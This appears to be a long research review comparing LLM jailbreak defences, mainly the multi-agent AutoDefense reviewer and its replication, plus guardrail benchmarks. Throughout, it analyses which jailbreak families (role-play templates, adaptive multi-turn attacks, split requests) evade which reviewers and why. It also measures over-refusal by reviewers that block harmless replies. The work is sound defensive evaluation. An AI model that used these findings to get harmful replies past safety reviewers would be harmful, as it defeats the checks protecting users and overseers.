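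The choice of model made more difference than the number of agents. With a single agent, attack success ranged from 7.44% to 28.31% depending on the model. A single GPT-3.5 reviewer had lower attack success than the main three-agent system (7.44% against 7.95%) and fewer false alarms (4.44% against 6.76%). Zeng and colleagues wanted a defence that could run on small open models, so GPT-3.5 didn't suit their purpose. But a developer without that constraint would have got better results by changing the reviewing model than by adding two agents.

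Most models' results changed more between one agent and two than between two and three, so giving the verdict to a separate judge seems to have mattered more than splitting the analysis. LLaMA-2-70b is the clearest exception. Adding a third agent cut the attack success rate from 10.92% to 6.05% but raised the false alarm rate from 5.34% to 13.12%.

Adding agents had opposite effects with GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2-7b. With three GPT-3.5 agents, attack success nearly doubled, from 7.44% to 13.95%, while false alarms fell from 4.44% to 0.96%. With three LLaMA-2-7b agents, attack success fell from 10.87% to 3.13%, but false alarms rose from 17.16% to 37.32%.

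Changing the strictness of a single reviewer could probably have produced most of this shift between missed attacks and over-refusal. Suppose again that a reviewer's scores for harmful and harmless items follow bell curves of equal width. A single LLaMA-2-7b reviewer strict enough to block 37.32% of harmless items would miss about 7% of harmful replies, compared with 5.6% for the three agents. A single GPT-3.5 reviewer lenient enough to block only 0.96% of harmless items would miss about 32%, compared with 25% for the three agents. The extra agents helped a little in both cases.

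The case for three agents is stronger with Mixtral and Vicuna-13b. With either model, attack success rose by at most slightly more than one percentage point, while false alarms fell by at least 80%. This is an improvement, although Vicuna-13b still missed almost half of the harmful replies. On this evidence, the main benefit of dividing the review was fewer false alarms on easy text.

Zeng and colleagues give more importance to accuracy, which combines the two kinds of error and was higher with three agents than with one for six of the nine models. It counts an attack as correctly handled whenever no harmful reply gets out, even if GPT-3.5 had refused without help. It also gives harmless items about 72% of the weight, as if the reviewers had judged each of the 1,000 items five times. A system with no reviewers would score about 84%, because it would release every harmless item and GPT-3.5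 would resist 44% of the attacks. The three LLaMA-2-7b agents, which stopped more attacks than any other version, scored 72%.

### Whether narrower tasks explain the results

Zeng and colleagues argue that weaker models often skip steps when a single agent has to follow long instructions and do several jobs in one pass. Separate agents receive shorter instructions and have to complete each step before the next one begins. If this is right, extra agents should help weak models most and make little difference to models that already follow instructions well.

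Vicuna-7b's results fit part of this account. As a single reviewer it blocked 37.84% of harmless items, which suggests that it was not doing the task properly, and with three agents it blocked only 2.40%. But the attack success rate rose from 13.33% to 22.31%. With Mistral-7b, another small model, it rose from 12.31% to 22.82%. The paper describes LLaMA-2-70b as a model that follows instructions well, yet extra agents changed its results a great deal.

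Whether adding agents raises or lowers attack success is more closely related to the model's family than to its size. All three LLaMA-2 models let fewer attacks through with three agents than with one, while five of the other six models let more through. Zeng and colleagues note that LLaMA-2's training emphasised safety more than Vicuna's did. Each additional agent may give the model another chance to follow its existing tendency, whether that is to refuse or to find nothing wrong.

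Transcripts in the paper's appendix offer some support for this. In a two-agent test on the fake-identity text, LLaMA-2-13b's analyser refused to analyse the text because it described something illegal. The judge then correctly blocked the reply. But an agent that refuses its task whenever a text looks dangerous is also likely to cause false alarms, which may partly explain why LLaMA-2-7b and LLaMA-2-70b raised so many.

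Vicuna-13b made the opposite mistake with jokes about a Muslim man who uses a wheelchair. Its intention analyser wrongly found them light-hearted, so its prompt analyser reconstructed requests for clean and harmless jokes, and the judge allowed the reply. On the same text, LLaMA-2-13b's intention analyser couldn't decide whether the jokes were harmful, but the judge blocked them anyway. These are single examples chosen by the researchers, so they show how a chain can fail or recover but not how often.

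The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of more agents from the effect of more reasoning. The single reviewer tended to write a short analysis, whereas the three agents had to write three separate pieces of text. A fairer comparison would include a single reviewer made to write as much as the three agents together. If it did equally well, the benefit would come from longer reasoning, and a chain of agents would be unnecessary.

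*Dynamic Guided and Domain Applicable Safeguards for Enhanced Security* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2024) offers stronger evidence that dividing a task can help. The agents in their defence, G4D, analyse the user's prompt, look up relevant facts on Wikipedia, reword the question if it seems unsafe, and advise the protected model on how to answer. Luo and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for every role. The success rate of general jailbreaks fell from 38% without a defence to 21% with one agent, 15% with two and 1% with three. All three versions answered harmless chemistry and biology questions almost equally well.

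In the versions of G4D with fewer agents, though, the protected model had to do the remaining analysis itself, in the same pass as its answer. G4D's improvement may come largely from finishing the analysis before the protected model begins to reply. AutoDefense already separates the review from the protected model, even with one agent, so dividing the review further would help it less.

### Llama Guard as a fourth agent

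Zeng and colleagues added Llama Guard to the chain as a fourth agent to reduce the many false alarms from LLaMA-2-7b. Llama Guard works best when given both a prompt and a reply, but AutoDefense hides the real prompt, so the system pairs the reply with each reconstructed prompt and has Llama Guard label every pair. If it labels none unsafe, the agent reports that the reply is safe. The judge uses this report alongside the other analyses.

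| LLaMA-2-7b version | Attack success | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10.87% | 17.16% |
| Three agents | 3.13% | 37.32% |
| Four agents, including Llama Guard | 11.08% | 6.80% |

Compared with three agents, the four-agent version cut false alarms by more than four fifths but let through about 216 harmful replies instead of 61. Attack success more than tripled, though it stayed low, as Zeng and colleagues say, compared with the undefended 55.74%. The four-agent version compares more favourably with one agent, with almost the same attack success and less than half as many false alarms.

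This is one of the clearer improvements in the experiment, and it came from adding a different kind of model instead of another copy of the same one. That fits the expectation that reviewers help more when they make different mistakes, although the judge weighed Llama Guard's report rather than taking a vote. The three-agent LLaMA-2-13b system still did better, with fewer missed attacks and almost the same false-alarm rate.

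Llama Guard may not reduce false alarms as well on more difficult text. Luo and colleagues tested a later version, Llama Guard 3, on questions about how to synthesise 60 common, harmless substances. It blocked 65% of the questions.

### What the extra agents cost

Zeng and colleagues measured how long LLaMA-2-13b took to review replies to 33 harmful prompts on a single Nvidia H100 processor. The average was 2.81 seconds with one agent, 5.53 with two and 6.95 with three. Three agents took about two and a half times as long as one. The user would wait this long in addition to the time the protected model took to write its reply.

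The paper calls the delay acceptable and argues that it depends on how much text the agents write, while the framework connecting them adds little. On this view, a single reviewer is faster mainly because it skips steps. That may be so, but a developer would still pay for the additional text. For LLaMA-2-13b, the extra 4.14 seconds per reply came with reductions of 1.49 percentage points in attack success and 2.48 points in false alarms. Newer hardware and models would change the times, so their ratio is more informative than the times themselves.

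AutoDefense also uses more input tokens. Luo and colleagues found an average of 1,800 for each harmless chemistry or biology question, compared with 100 for the same model without a defence.

### Tests by other researchers

Two different systems are called AutoDefense. *AutoJailbreak* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) reports very good results for its own version, which rewrites suspicious prompts in two ways, filters the resulting replies and has another model pick the better one. For GPT-3.5 under one of the paper's attacks, harmful replies fell from 91.7% without the defence to 1.1% with it, while off-topic replies rose from 2.1% to 6.5% and refusals from 6.2% to 92.4%. The paper cites the other AutoDefense, the chain of reviewers by Zeng and colleagues, but does not test it, so these figures are not evidence about that system.

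Luo and colleagues compared the original AutoDefense with G4D. They used Vicuna-13B both as the protected model and for all the agents. Most of the prompts other than the direct requests were jailbreaks that had already worked on other models.

| Attack | Attempts | Success without defence | Success with AutoDefense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests about dangerous substances | 150 | 53.3% | 14.0% |
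| AutoDAN (automatically optimised templates) | 200 | 89.5% | 12.5% |
| Simple Adaptive Attacks (adapted templates) | 53 | 94.3% | 5.7% |
| DeepInception (role-play) | 32 | 87.5% | 59.4% |
| PAIR (rewrites by another model) | 9 | 77.8% | 33.3% |
| GCG (optimised suffixes) | 6 | 100% | 50.0% |

Using Vicuna-13B put AutoDefense at a disadvantage, since Zeng and colleagues had already found that model to be one of the worst reviewers. The results for PAIR and GCG come from too few attempts to mean much. Luo and colleagues also report no false-alarm rate for AutoDefense and no comparison with a single reviewer, so we can't tell from their test whether the extra agents helped.

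The same reviewers missed about 6% of the harmful replies produced by Simple Adaptive Attacks and about 68% of those produced by DeepInception. Zeng and colleagues had expected much smaller differences between attacks, and their own test seemed to support this. In that test, three LLaMA-2-13b agents cut DeepInception's success rate against GPT-3.5 from 36% to 2%. Their stronger reviewing model may explain much of the gap between the two studies, which also used different protected models and graders. But role-play attacks such as DeepInception tend to produce replies in the form of a story, which a weak reviewer may treat as harmless fiction.

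Luo and colleagues also ran AutoDefense and G4D together. On most of the attacks, the combination did as well as or better than either defence alone. Against Simple Adaptive Attacks, however, 12 of 53 attempts succeeded, compared with 3 for AutoDefense alone and 19 for G4D alone. This means AutoDefense missed about 12 of the 19 harmful replies that remained after G4D, compared with 3 of about 50 without it. G4D changes the prompt and therefore the reply, and the remaining harmful replies were apparently much harder for the reviewers to recognise. A miss rate measured on an unprotected model's replies may therefore be too low for a reviewer that works behind another defence.

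## A repeat of AutoDefense with three jailbreak templates

Zeng and colleagues ran their main test with a single attack prompt. In 2025, Wit and Pang at the University of Luxembourg repeated the GPT-3.5 part of the experiment with that prompt and two others. Every version of the defence let fewer attacks through than no defence. With each prompt, a single reviewer missed far fewer attacks than two or three agents did. However, it also blocked many more harmless replies.

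### How the repeat worked

Wit and Pang put each of the 390 questions used by Zeng and colleagues into three jailbreak templates and collected one reply per question and template. GPT-3.5 was both the protected model and the model used for every reviewer. All versions of the defence judged the same replies, so any difference between versions comes from the reviewing.

Their "original attack" is the AutoDefense prompt, which bans refusals. BetterDan is a role-play template that asks the model to answer as a crude character without restrictions. JB also uses role play, but it asks for two answers to each question, one from the ordinary assistant and one from an unrestricted character.

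Without reviewers, BetterDan succeeded 29.74% of the time, JB 55.13% and the original attack 48.72%. Zeng and colleagues had measured 55.74% for the original attack, and Wit and Pang attribute the drop to improvements in GPT-3.5's safety training. That may be right, but the two studies also used different graders, which could explain some of the drop.

The repeat used GPT-4.1, a stronger OpenAI model, as the grader. It read the jailbreak prompt together with the reply and answered either "True" (harmful) or "False". Its instructions came from *AttackEval* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study of how to measure the effectiveness of attack prompts. One aim of the repeat was to test newer models, but only the grader was new.

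### Reading the paper's labels

Wit and Pang count an ethical reply as positive, so a false positive is a missed attack and a false negative is a harmless reply that the defence blocked. The rise in false positives that they list as a trade-off in their abstract therefore means the defence missed more attacks.

Their discussion conflicts with these definitions in several places. The share of harmful replies caught fell with each added agent, but they take the fall in false negatives as a sign of "improved sensitivity in identifying unsafe content". Precision, here the share of released replies that were harmless, fell in their results (from 0.92 to 0.53 for JB), but they write that it rose for every template. They also swap JB's counts of 175 harmless and 215 harmful replies. When the reviewers blocked a harmless reply, the discussion sometimes faults the grader for being too cautious, although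 the grader had passed the reply.

Elsewhere they apply the definitions correctly. They call a missed attack the most serious error and conclude that extra agents were worthwhile for BetterDan but not for the other two templates. This conclusion is more cautious than the abstract suggests.

### Missed attacks and false alarms

The table restates their counts. Attack success is the number of missed attacks divided by all 390 prompts.

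| Template | Agents | Attacks missed | Miss rate | Harmless replies blocked | False-alarm rate | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BetterDan | 1 | 5 of 116 | 4.3% | 200 of 274 | 73.0% | 1.3% |
| BetterDan | 2 | 29 of 116 | 25.0% | 26 of 274 | 9.5% | 7.4% |
| BetterDan | 3 | 31 of 116 | 26.7% | 3 of 274 | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| JB | 1 | 6 of 215 | 2.8% | 110 of 175 | 62.9% | 1.5% |
| JB | 2 | 82 of 215 | 38.1% | 40 of 175 | 22.9% | 21.0% |
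| JB | 3 | 139 of 215 | 64.7% | 19 of 175 | 10.9% | 35.6% |
| Original | 1 | 5 of 190 | 2.6% | 27 of 200 | 13.5% | 1.3% |
| Original | 2 | 36 of 190 | 18.9% | 7 of 200 | 3.5% | 9.2% |
| Original | 3 | 41 of 190 | 21.6% | 2 of 200 | 1.0% | 10.5% |

Across the three templates, one reviewer missed 16 of 521 harmful replies, two agents missed 147 and three missed 211. One reviewer also blocked 337 of 649 harmless replies, compared with 73 for two agents and 24 for three. The difference in missed attacks between one reviewer and several is much too large to be due to chance. The difference between two agents and three is less certain. It is only two replies for BetterDan and five for the original attack, though it is 57 for JB.

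The single reviewer's low miss rate looks less impressive because it rejected about 80% of all BetterDan replies and 82% of all JB replies, harmful or not. It separated harmful from harmless replies well only with the original attack, where it caught 97% of the harmful replies and blocked 13.5% of the harmless ones.

An attacker can also choose the template. Someone who always used JB, the most effective of the three without a defence, would succeed 55% of the time with no reviewers, less than 2% with one agent, 21% with two and 36% with three. The three-agent version's better results against BetterDan would not help much, because an attacker who knew about them would use JB instead.

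Wit and Pang compare their results for the original attack with those of Zeng and colleagues, but only for two and three agents. Attack success rose slightly with the third agent in both studies, so Wit and Pang conclude that the trends agree. Including the one-agent results would have made the agreement more informative, since Zeng and colleagues also found that a single GPT-3.5 reviewer missed the fewest attacks. The false-alarm rates are not equivalent, because Zeng and colleagues measured theirs on everyday requests, while Wit and Pang divide theirs by the number of attack prompts.

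### Whether the extra agents judged better

Extra agents lowered the false-alarm rate but raised the share of attacks missed, so they may simply have made the defence more lenient. A rough check is to estimate how many attacks a single reviewer would miss if it were lenient enough to match the three agents' false-alarm rate. The estimates below again assume that a reviewer's scores for harmful and harmless replies follow bell curves of equal width.

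| Template | False-alarm rate to match | Miss rate, three agents | Estimated miss rate, one lenient reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BetterDan | 1.1% | 26.7% | about 88% |
| JB | 10.9% | 64.7% | about 36% |
| Original | 1.0% | 21.6% | about 24% |

Three agents were much better than one at telling harmful replies from harmless ones with BetterDan, clearly worse with JB, and about equally good with the original attack. In that last case, the extra agents seem only to have made the defence more lenient, while tripling the number of model calls. The BetterDan estimate is the least reliable, because it extrapolates from a reviewer that blocked 73% of harmless replies to one that blocks 1%, but the three agents' advantage is large enough that it would remain even if the estimate were off by a good deal.

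This result is better for multi-agent review than the raw miss rates suggest, but only for one of the three templates, and a developer can't assume attackers will use only that one.

### Replies that refuse and then comply

Unlike the other templates, JB makes the model answer twice, first as the ordinary assistant, which often refuses, and then as an unrestricted character, whose answer may be harmful. Wit and Pang looked at replies that the reviewers wrongly allowed and found that the refusal had often misled the reviewers. In one case, the two-agent version allowed a reply because the first answer declined to help plan a prison escape, even though the second offered to help.

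AutoDefense hides the prompt from its reviewers as a precaution, but the JB template partly defeats this because its instructions determine the form of the reply, which the reviewers do read.

A controlled experiment supports the idea that a refusal can mislead a reviewer. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked eleven models which of two texts was safer. The texts were identical except that one began with an apology for not being able to help, so a good judge would have called it a tie. Nine models tended to prefer the text with the apology. On a scale where 100 means always preferring it, GPT-4 Turbo scored 97 and GPT-4o scored 83. The effect was much smaller when the two texts came from different models, which is closer to ordinary use. Panels of several models reduced the effect but did not remove it. The experiment did not include GPT-3.5, and the models compared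 two texts rather than deciding whether to allow or block one.

But misleading refusals can't be the whole explanation, because the single reviewer read the same JB replies and missed only six. Something about the chain must have made the problem worse.

Wit and Pang suggest that dividing the task may cause agents to lose sight of the whole. The LessWrong post *architecture matters for multi agent security* describes a similar effect in agents that carry out tasks, where agents that would have refused a harmful request can accept it when it is split up. The post also reports that the effects of different architectures were inconsistent across settings. But in AutoDefense the judge receives the complete reply again before giving a verdict, so it isn't missing any of the text.

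Misses may also have risen again with the third agent because the judge mixed up the other agents' commentary with the reply, though this is a guess from the judges' explanations in a few transcripts. One question asked how criminals avoid surveillance, and the reply listed techniques. In the three-agent version, the judge described what it was assessing as an analysis of such techniques together with some reconstructed requests, and found that this complied with the rules. It appears to have judged the commentary along with the reply. The other agents have instructions to describe the reply fairly and "without judgment", so their commentary will usually sound neutral and informative even when the reply is not. Judging the two together will make the judge too lenient, and a second analyst adds more neutral text.

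Five of the six JB replies that the single reviewer missed also got past the two-agent and three-agent versions. Two of these five replies answered the question directly in both halves. One listed programming languages that malware authors commonly use, and the other was the reply about surveillance. All three versions of the defence classed such information as factual or educational. Adding agents did not help here, as one would expect when every agent is the same model and applies the same standard of harm.

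Three agents missed 57 more JB replies overall than two agents did, but they also caught several that two agents had missed. Wit and Pang see this as evidence of complex interactions between the agents. Some of it could be randomness, since a language model may give different verdicts on the same text across runs.

### Why the summary scores favour different numbers of agents

To compare the three versions, Wit and Pang use two scores that combine both kinds of error. Let R be the number of harmless replies released, C the attacks caught, M the attacks missed and B the harmless replies blocked. By their labels,

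F1 = 2R / (2R + M + B)

P4 = 4RC / (4RC + (R + C)(M + B))

F1, a standard score for classifiers, leaves out C, so catching attacks does not directly raise the score. Its value also depends on which class the researcher calls positive. *Extending F1 metric, probabilistic approach* (2022) introduced P4, which corrects both problems by adding two terms for the negative class. P4 is the harmonic mean of the two possible F1 scores, so it is low if either of them is low.

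| Template | Agents | F1, harmless as positive | F1, harmful as positive | P4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BetterDan | 1 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| BetterDan | 2 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| BetterDan | 3 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| JB | 1 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| JB | 2 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| JB | 3 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Original | 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Original | 2 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Original | 3 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

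Wit and Pang report the first and last of these scores. Three agents score best on both for BetterDan, two for JB and one for the original attack. One agent scores best for JB on the middle score, which is calculated here from their counts. So the best number of agents for JB, judged by F1, depends on an arbitrary choice of label.

Three agents work best with BetterDan because most of its replies were harmless and the single reviewer blocked nearly three quarters of those harmless replies. Going from one agent to three removed 197 false alarms and added 26 missed attacks. With the original attack, the single reviewer raised only 27 false alarms, and extra agents added more than 30 missed attacks, so they could not reduce the total number of errors. JB falls between the two. With JB, two agents made slightly more errors than one (122 against 116) but divided them more evenly between harmful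 and harmless replies, which raises the P4 score.

Both scores add M and B, which treats a missed attack and a blocked harmless reply as equally bad, although Wit and Pang do not think they are. With equal weights, the single reviewer makes the fewest errors for JB and the original attack. It is also best for BetterDan if one missed attack counts as much as eight or more blocked harmless replies. A developer could reasonably use a different ratio for questions about pornography than for questions about weapons, but neither score allows for that.

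### What the harmless replies were

The false-alarm rates are harder to interpret than the miss rates, because every "harmless" reply in the experiment was a response to a jailbreak attempt rather than an ordinary request. Some of these replies were already refusals, and blocking a refusal makes no difference to the user, since the system replaces it with another refusal. The single reviewer's 73% false-alarm rate for BetterDan is therefore not an estimate of how much normal traffic it would block.

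Other harmless replies did answer the question, but the question was not obviously dangerous. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) had created the questions for *Do Anything Now* by asking GPT-4 for 30 in each of 13 areas that OpenAI's usage policy restricted at the time, including financial, legal and health advice as well as fraud and malware. By their measure, an early version of GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions without a jailbreak. The rate was 97% for political lobbying and 5% for illegal activity.

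Blocking this kind of answer would matter to real users. One example from Wit and Pang was a request for a high-risk investment strategy based on gambling and speculative markets. The reply recommended diversifying and preparing for losses. The one-reviewer and two-agent setups blocked it, while the three-agent setup allowed it. The results were the same for a request for violent video content, where the reply suggested a horror-film chase and a fight between superheroes. These examples support the view that three agents handle borderline material more sensibly, but the paper doesn't separate such answers from refusals, so we can't tell how many of the 313 false alarms that three agents avoided would have mattered to users.

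### Doubtful labels

Wit and Pang also disagreed with the grader, GPT-4.1, in some cases. It had judged a reply that named pornography websites harmless, so when all three versions of the defence blocked the reply, each block counted as a false alarm. Wit and Pang thought the reviewers were right to block it. This was one of only two false alarms by the three-agent version on the original attack. The researchers also thought it debatable whether a general description of counterfeiting equipment, with repeated warnings that counterfeiting is a crime, should count as harmful.

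Several of the persistent JB misses look doubtful too. In one, the second answer promised to help find resources but gave none. In another, it offered one sentence about what kind of content promotes discrimination, which is arguably what the question asked for. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (Liu et al., 2026) argues that graders that look mainly for harmfulness substantially overestimate attack success. It puts replies that fail to help the attacker, or that give incorrect information, in separate categories.

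The grader may also have missed some successful attacks, because it saw the jailbreak prompt as well as the reply. Zeng and colleagues gave their grader the plain question instead of the jailbreak prompt. *JailMeter* (2026) compared eight grading methods and found that the text of a jailbreak can cause graders with simple prompts to miss successful attacks.

Shu and colleagues also offer a four-level scale that includes "partial rejection" and "partial obedience". Wit and Pang used the two-level version, so a reply that both refuses and complies had to be labelled as one or the other.

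Correcting the labels would probably change the rates more than the ranking. The single reviewer blocked at least 133 of the 139 JB replies that three agents missed. If some of those replies were harmless, the three agents would have missed fewer attacks, and the single reviewer would have raised even more false alarms. It would still have missed the fewest attacks. The grading will be difficult to repeat exactly after 14 January 2027, when OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4.1.

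### Different instructions for one agent and several

A more basic problem with the comparison between one agent and several is that the instructions changed along with the number of agents. Wit and Pang asked the single reviewer whether a text was suitable to show to a user, without giving it a list of rules or steps to follow. In the two- and three-agent versions, the judge received three rules from OpenAI's policy and a prior analysis of the reply.

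"Suitable" is a broader and vaguer standard than "breaks one of these rules". It could easily lead a reviewer to reject a rude but harmless answer, and the BetterDan template includes an instruction to be rude. This may be one reason the single reviewer's false-alarm rate was much higher for BetterDan than for the original attack.

The examples in the instructions probably matter less. The single reviewer was given one worked example, about cutting down a stop sign, in which the verdict was to block. That could have encouraged strictness, but the judges in the other two versions were given the same text with the same verdict and were much more lenient. The example may still have influenced the single reviewer more, because it had less other guidance.

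Zeng and colleagues gave their single reviewer both the rules and the steps. With GPT-3.5, attack success still rose by 6.5 percentage points from one agent to three, compared with 9.2 points for the same attack in the repeat. The single reviewer's shorter instructions in the repeat may therefore account for part of its advantage there.

The result also complicates Zeng and colleagues' explanation that their single reviewer outperformed Self Defense because of its step-by-step analysis. In the repeat, a single reviewer without this analysis let through only 1.3% of original attacks. That reviewer used a different model and question, so both findings can be true, but a short prompt is evidently enough to make a reviewer strict.

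The two-agent and three-agent setups are easier to compare, because both judges worked from the same rules and the main change was to split the analysis between two agents. Adding the third agent was a clear gain with BetterDan, where false alarms fell from 26 to 3 and missed attacks rose by two. With JB, false alarms fell by 21 but missed attacks rose by 57.

### Delay and cost

Wit and Pang report that the defence took about two seconds per interaction, but they don't give separate times for one, two and three agents. They ran the reviewers on OpenAI's servers, so the figure includes network delays and depends on how busy the service was. Each agent in a chain waits for the one before it, so a provider can't shorten the delay by running them at the same time, as it could with reviewers that vote. Wit and Pang doubt that large commercial services would accept the extra delay and computing.

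They argue for the chain on the grounds that GPT-4.1, which they used as a grader, can cost up to ten times as much as GPT-3.5. But three agents need at least three calls to the model, and the later agents also have to read what the earlier ones wrote, so the chain would at best cost about a third as much as a single GPT-4.1 reviewer. The experiment can't show how much accuracy a developer would give up for that saving, because it treats GPT-4.1's verdicts as the correct answers.

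## Benchmark comparisons across families of attack

Wit and Pang found that the same three agents did well against one jailbreak template and badly against another. Two larger studies each tested nine attacks and also measured false alarms and delay. Wang and colleagues tested 13 guardrails on two open models. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 defences inside an AI agent, a system that can plan, store memories and use tools. Neither study varied the number of reviewers, so the results can help decide which reviewer to choose and what it should read, but not how many to use.

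In both studies, some reviewers substantially reduced average attack success. But the averages combine attacks that the reviewers stopped almost completely with attacks that they barely affected.

### Five reviewers and nine attacks

Nine of the 13 guardrails in the study by Wang and colleagues are versions of five reviewers. Llama Guard, WildGuard and GuardReasoner are guard models, and GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning before its verdict. Each has one version that reads only the prompt and another that reads the prompt and the reply together. SelfDefend instructs a second language model to check the prompt, either by looking for harmful passages ("Direct") or by first summarising the user's intention ("Intent"). Prompt Guard, from Meta, is a much smaller classifier that looks for signs of an attack in the prompt.

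The attacks consisted of 1,000 jailbreak prompts that people had shared online, 600 prompts from a multi-turn attack, 315 harmful requests in Bengali, and six methods that each started from the same 100 harmful instructions. GPT-4o graded the replies from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success, so the results leave out attacks that drew partial help.

The harmless text consisted of 805 everyday instructions from AlpacaEval and 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench that look harmful but are not. In the table, a delay or memory score of 0 means the least delay or memory use among the 13 guardrails, and 100 means the most.

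| Reviewer | Reads | Attack success, Llama-3-8B | Attack success, Vicuna-13B | False alarms, OR-Bench | Delay | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.7% | 62.3% | – | – | – |
| Llama Guard | Prompt | 22.7% | 50.6% | about 5% | 0 | 28 |
| Llama Guard | Prompt and reply | 22.5% | 50.3% | about 1% | 5 | 29 |
| SelfDefend (Direct) | Prompt | 16.0% | 24.0% | 22.1% | 2 | 27 |
| SelfDefend (Intent) | Prompt | 15.0% | 19.9% | about 9% | 3 | 27 |
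| WildGuard | Prompt | 14.3% | 18.5% | about 12% | 12 | 59 |
| WildGuard | Prompt and reply | 15.8% | 22.5% | about 2% | 26 | 59 |
| Prompt Guard | Prompt | 16.3% | 34.3% | about 2% | 1 | 0 |
| GuardReasoner | Prompt | 13.5% | 15.6% | about 10% | 82 | 100 |
| GuardReasoner | Prompt and reply | 14.1% | 19.2% | about 2% | 100 | 100 |

The false-alarm rates marked "about" are estimates from scores that rank each guardrail on a scale from worst to best. They assume that the best guardrail blocked almost nothing, so they could be up to three percentage points too low. The paper gives Vicuna's undefended average as 64.9%, but the nine figures it reports average 62.3%.

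Letting a reviewer see the reply as well as the prompt greatly reduced false alarms. For WildGuard they fell from about 12% to about 2%, while attack success on Llama-3 rose only from 14.3% to 15.8%. GuardReasoner had similar results. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the context the reply adds. A question that sounds dangerous often gets an obviously harmless answer. False alarms were rarer on AlpacaEval's everyday instructions, where the worst guardrail, which was not a reviewer, blocked 8.3%.

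Some reviewers came in two versions, one that checked only the prompt and one that read the reply, and the version that read the reply was always slower. Checking only the prompt sometimes shortened the response time during an attack. SelfDefend adds almost no delay on ordinary traffic because it checks the prompt while the protected model is already running. GuardReasoner is the slowest reviewer and needs the most memory because it writes out its reasoning. Most of the other guardrails added no more than half a second.

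Wang and colleagues also combine five equally weighted measures into one score. Prompt Guard ranks first despite letting through 60% of attack prompts, and the prompt version of GuardReasoner ranks last despite having the lowest attack success on both models. Delay and memory make up two fifths of the score, so the ranking favours fast guardrails that use little memory. A developer worried about weapons instructions would weight the measures very differently.

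### The attack that no reviewer stopped

X-Teaming largely explains why no reviewer brought the Llama-3 average below 13%. This attack uses several models to plan a conversation, send messages to the protected model and revise them based on its replies. It succeeded 91% of the time without a guardrail, 94% with SelfDefend (Intent) and 95% with GuardReasoner checking replies. Those small increases could easily be due to chance, since there were only 100 attempts.

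Across the eight attacks other than X-Teaming, the average success rate fell from 15.2% with no guardrail to 5.1% with SelfDefend (Intent) and 4.0% with GuardReasoner checking replies. Neither reviewer reduced X-Teaming's success rate.

X-Teaming probably had several advantages. It attacked the whole system, including the reviewer, so the attacker could try something else when a message was blocked. The attacking model had 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set in training), four times as many as the Llama-3 model it was attacking. The harm also builds up over several turns. Wang and colleagues call the versions that read replies "session-level" because they take account of the dialogue, but this did not help them against X-Teaming.

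The grader, GPT-4o, also had an advantage because it had access to the harmful objective behind each conversation, which the reviewer had to infer. A reply that supplies one part of a harmful plan may look harmless without the rest of the plan.

Results for ActorAttack, the study's other multi-turn attack, suggest that an attack's ability to adapt matters a lot. ActorAttack also approaches its goal indirectly, but the study used a fixed set of prompts for it. Using GuardReasoner to review replies cut the attack's success rate on Llama-3 from 22.7% to 10.7%. Reviewers that checked prompts often missed the attack, and even GuardReasoner let 74% of the messages through. Llama-3 itself provided much of the protection in those cases.

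### Which attacks get past which reviewers

The attack families are easier to compare on Vicuna, because most attacks succeed against it and leave the reviewer more to catch. The table gives attack success in per cent. GCG adds optimised suffixes, AutoDAN optimises whole templates, and TAP uses another model to rewrite the prompt along several branches and drop the weak ones. LLM-Fuzzer mutates jailbreak templates written by people, and DrAttack splits a request into innocent-looking pieces.

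| Attack | No guardrail | Prompt Guard | SelfDefend (Intent) | WildGuard, prompt | WildGuard, reply | GuardReasoner, prompt | GuardReasoner, reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared online | 47.4 | 0.0 | 5.7 | 0.7 | 6.6 | 0.0 | 5.0 |
| GCG | 89 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| AutoDAN | 66 | 24 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| TAP | 53 | 57 | 14 | 4 | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| LLM-Fuzzer | 82 | 2 | 21 | 1 | 41 | 4 | 48 |
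| DrAttack | 78 | 77 | 1 | 33 | 9 | 15 | 4 |
| Bengali requests | 25.4 | 25.4 | 12.7 | 18.7 | 19.4 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| ActorAttack | 23.8 | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.7 | 16.5 | 14.3 | 10.0 |
| X-Teaming | 96 | 98 | 96 | 92 | 93 | 94 | 90 |

Prompt Guard stopped every jailbreak from the web and nearly all of LLM-Fuzzer's mutated templates because they contain recognisable jailbreak wording. It had almost no effect on TAP, DrAttack, Bengali requests or the multi-turn attacks, whose prompts have no such wording. For example, a harmful question in plain Bengali doesn't try to override the model's instructions.

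SelfDefend's two sets of instructions performed very differently against DrAttack. The attack succeeded 33% of the time against the Direct version, which looks for harmful passages, and 1% of the time against the Intent version. This would be expected if no single piece of the prompt looks harmful but the pieces add up to a clear request. Reading the reply also helps, because the protected model has by then put the pieces together. DrAttack's success rate against WildGuard was 33% when WildGuard read only the prompt and 9% when it also read the reply.

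With LLM-Fuzzer the order is reversed. WildGuard and GuardReasoner left its success rate at 1% and 4% when they read only the prompt, but at 41% and 48% when they also read the reply. LLM-Fuzzer can send up to 200 queries, and Vicuna gives harmful answers readily, so the attacker probably had many chances to find one that the reviewer would pass. On Llama-3, which refuses more often, the same two reviewers left LLM-Fuzzer at only 9% and 5%. A developer able to run both checks would have reason to review the prompt and the reply separately, though this would raise more false alarms than either check alone.

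When attack prompts do not change in response to the reviewer, dividing attack success with the reviewer by attack success without it gives an approximate miss rate for replies. For GuardReasoner on Vicuna the miss rates are:

| Attack | Approximate miss rate |
|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 2% |
| GCG | 3% |
| DrAttack | 5% |
| Shared online | 11% |
| Bengali requests | 24% |
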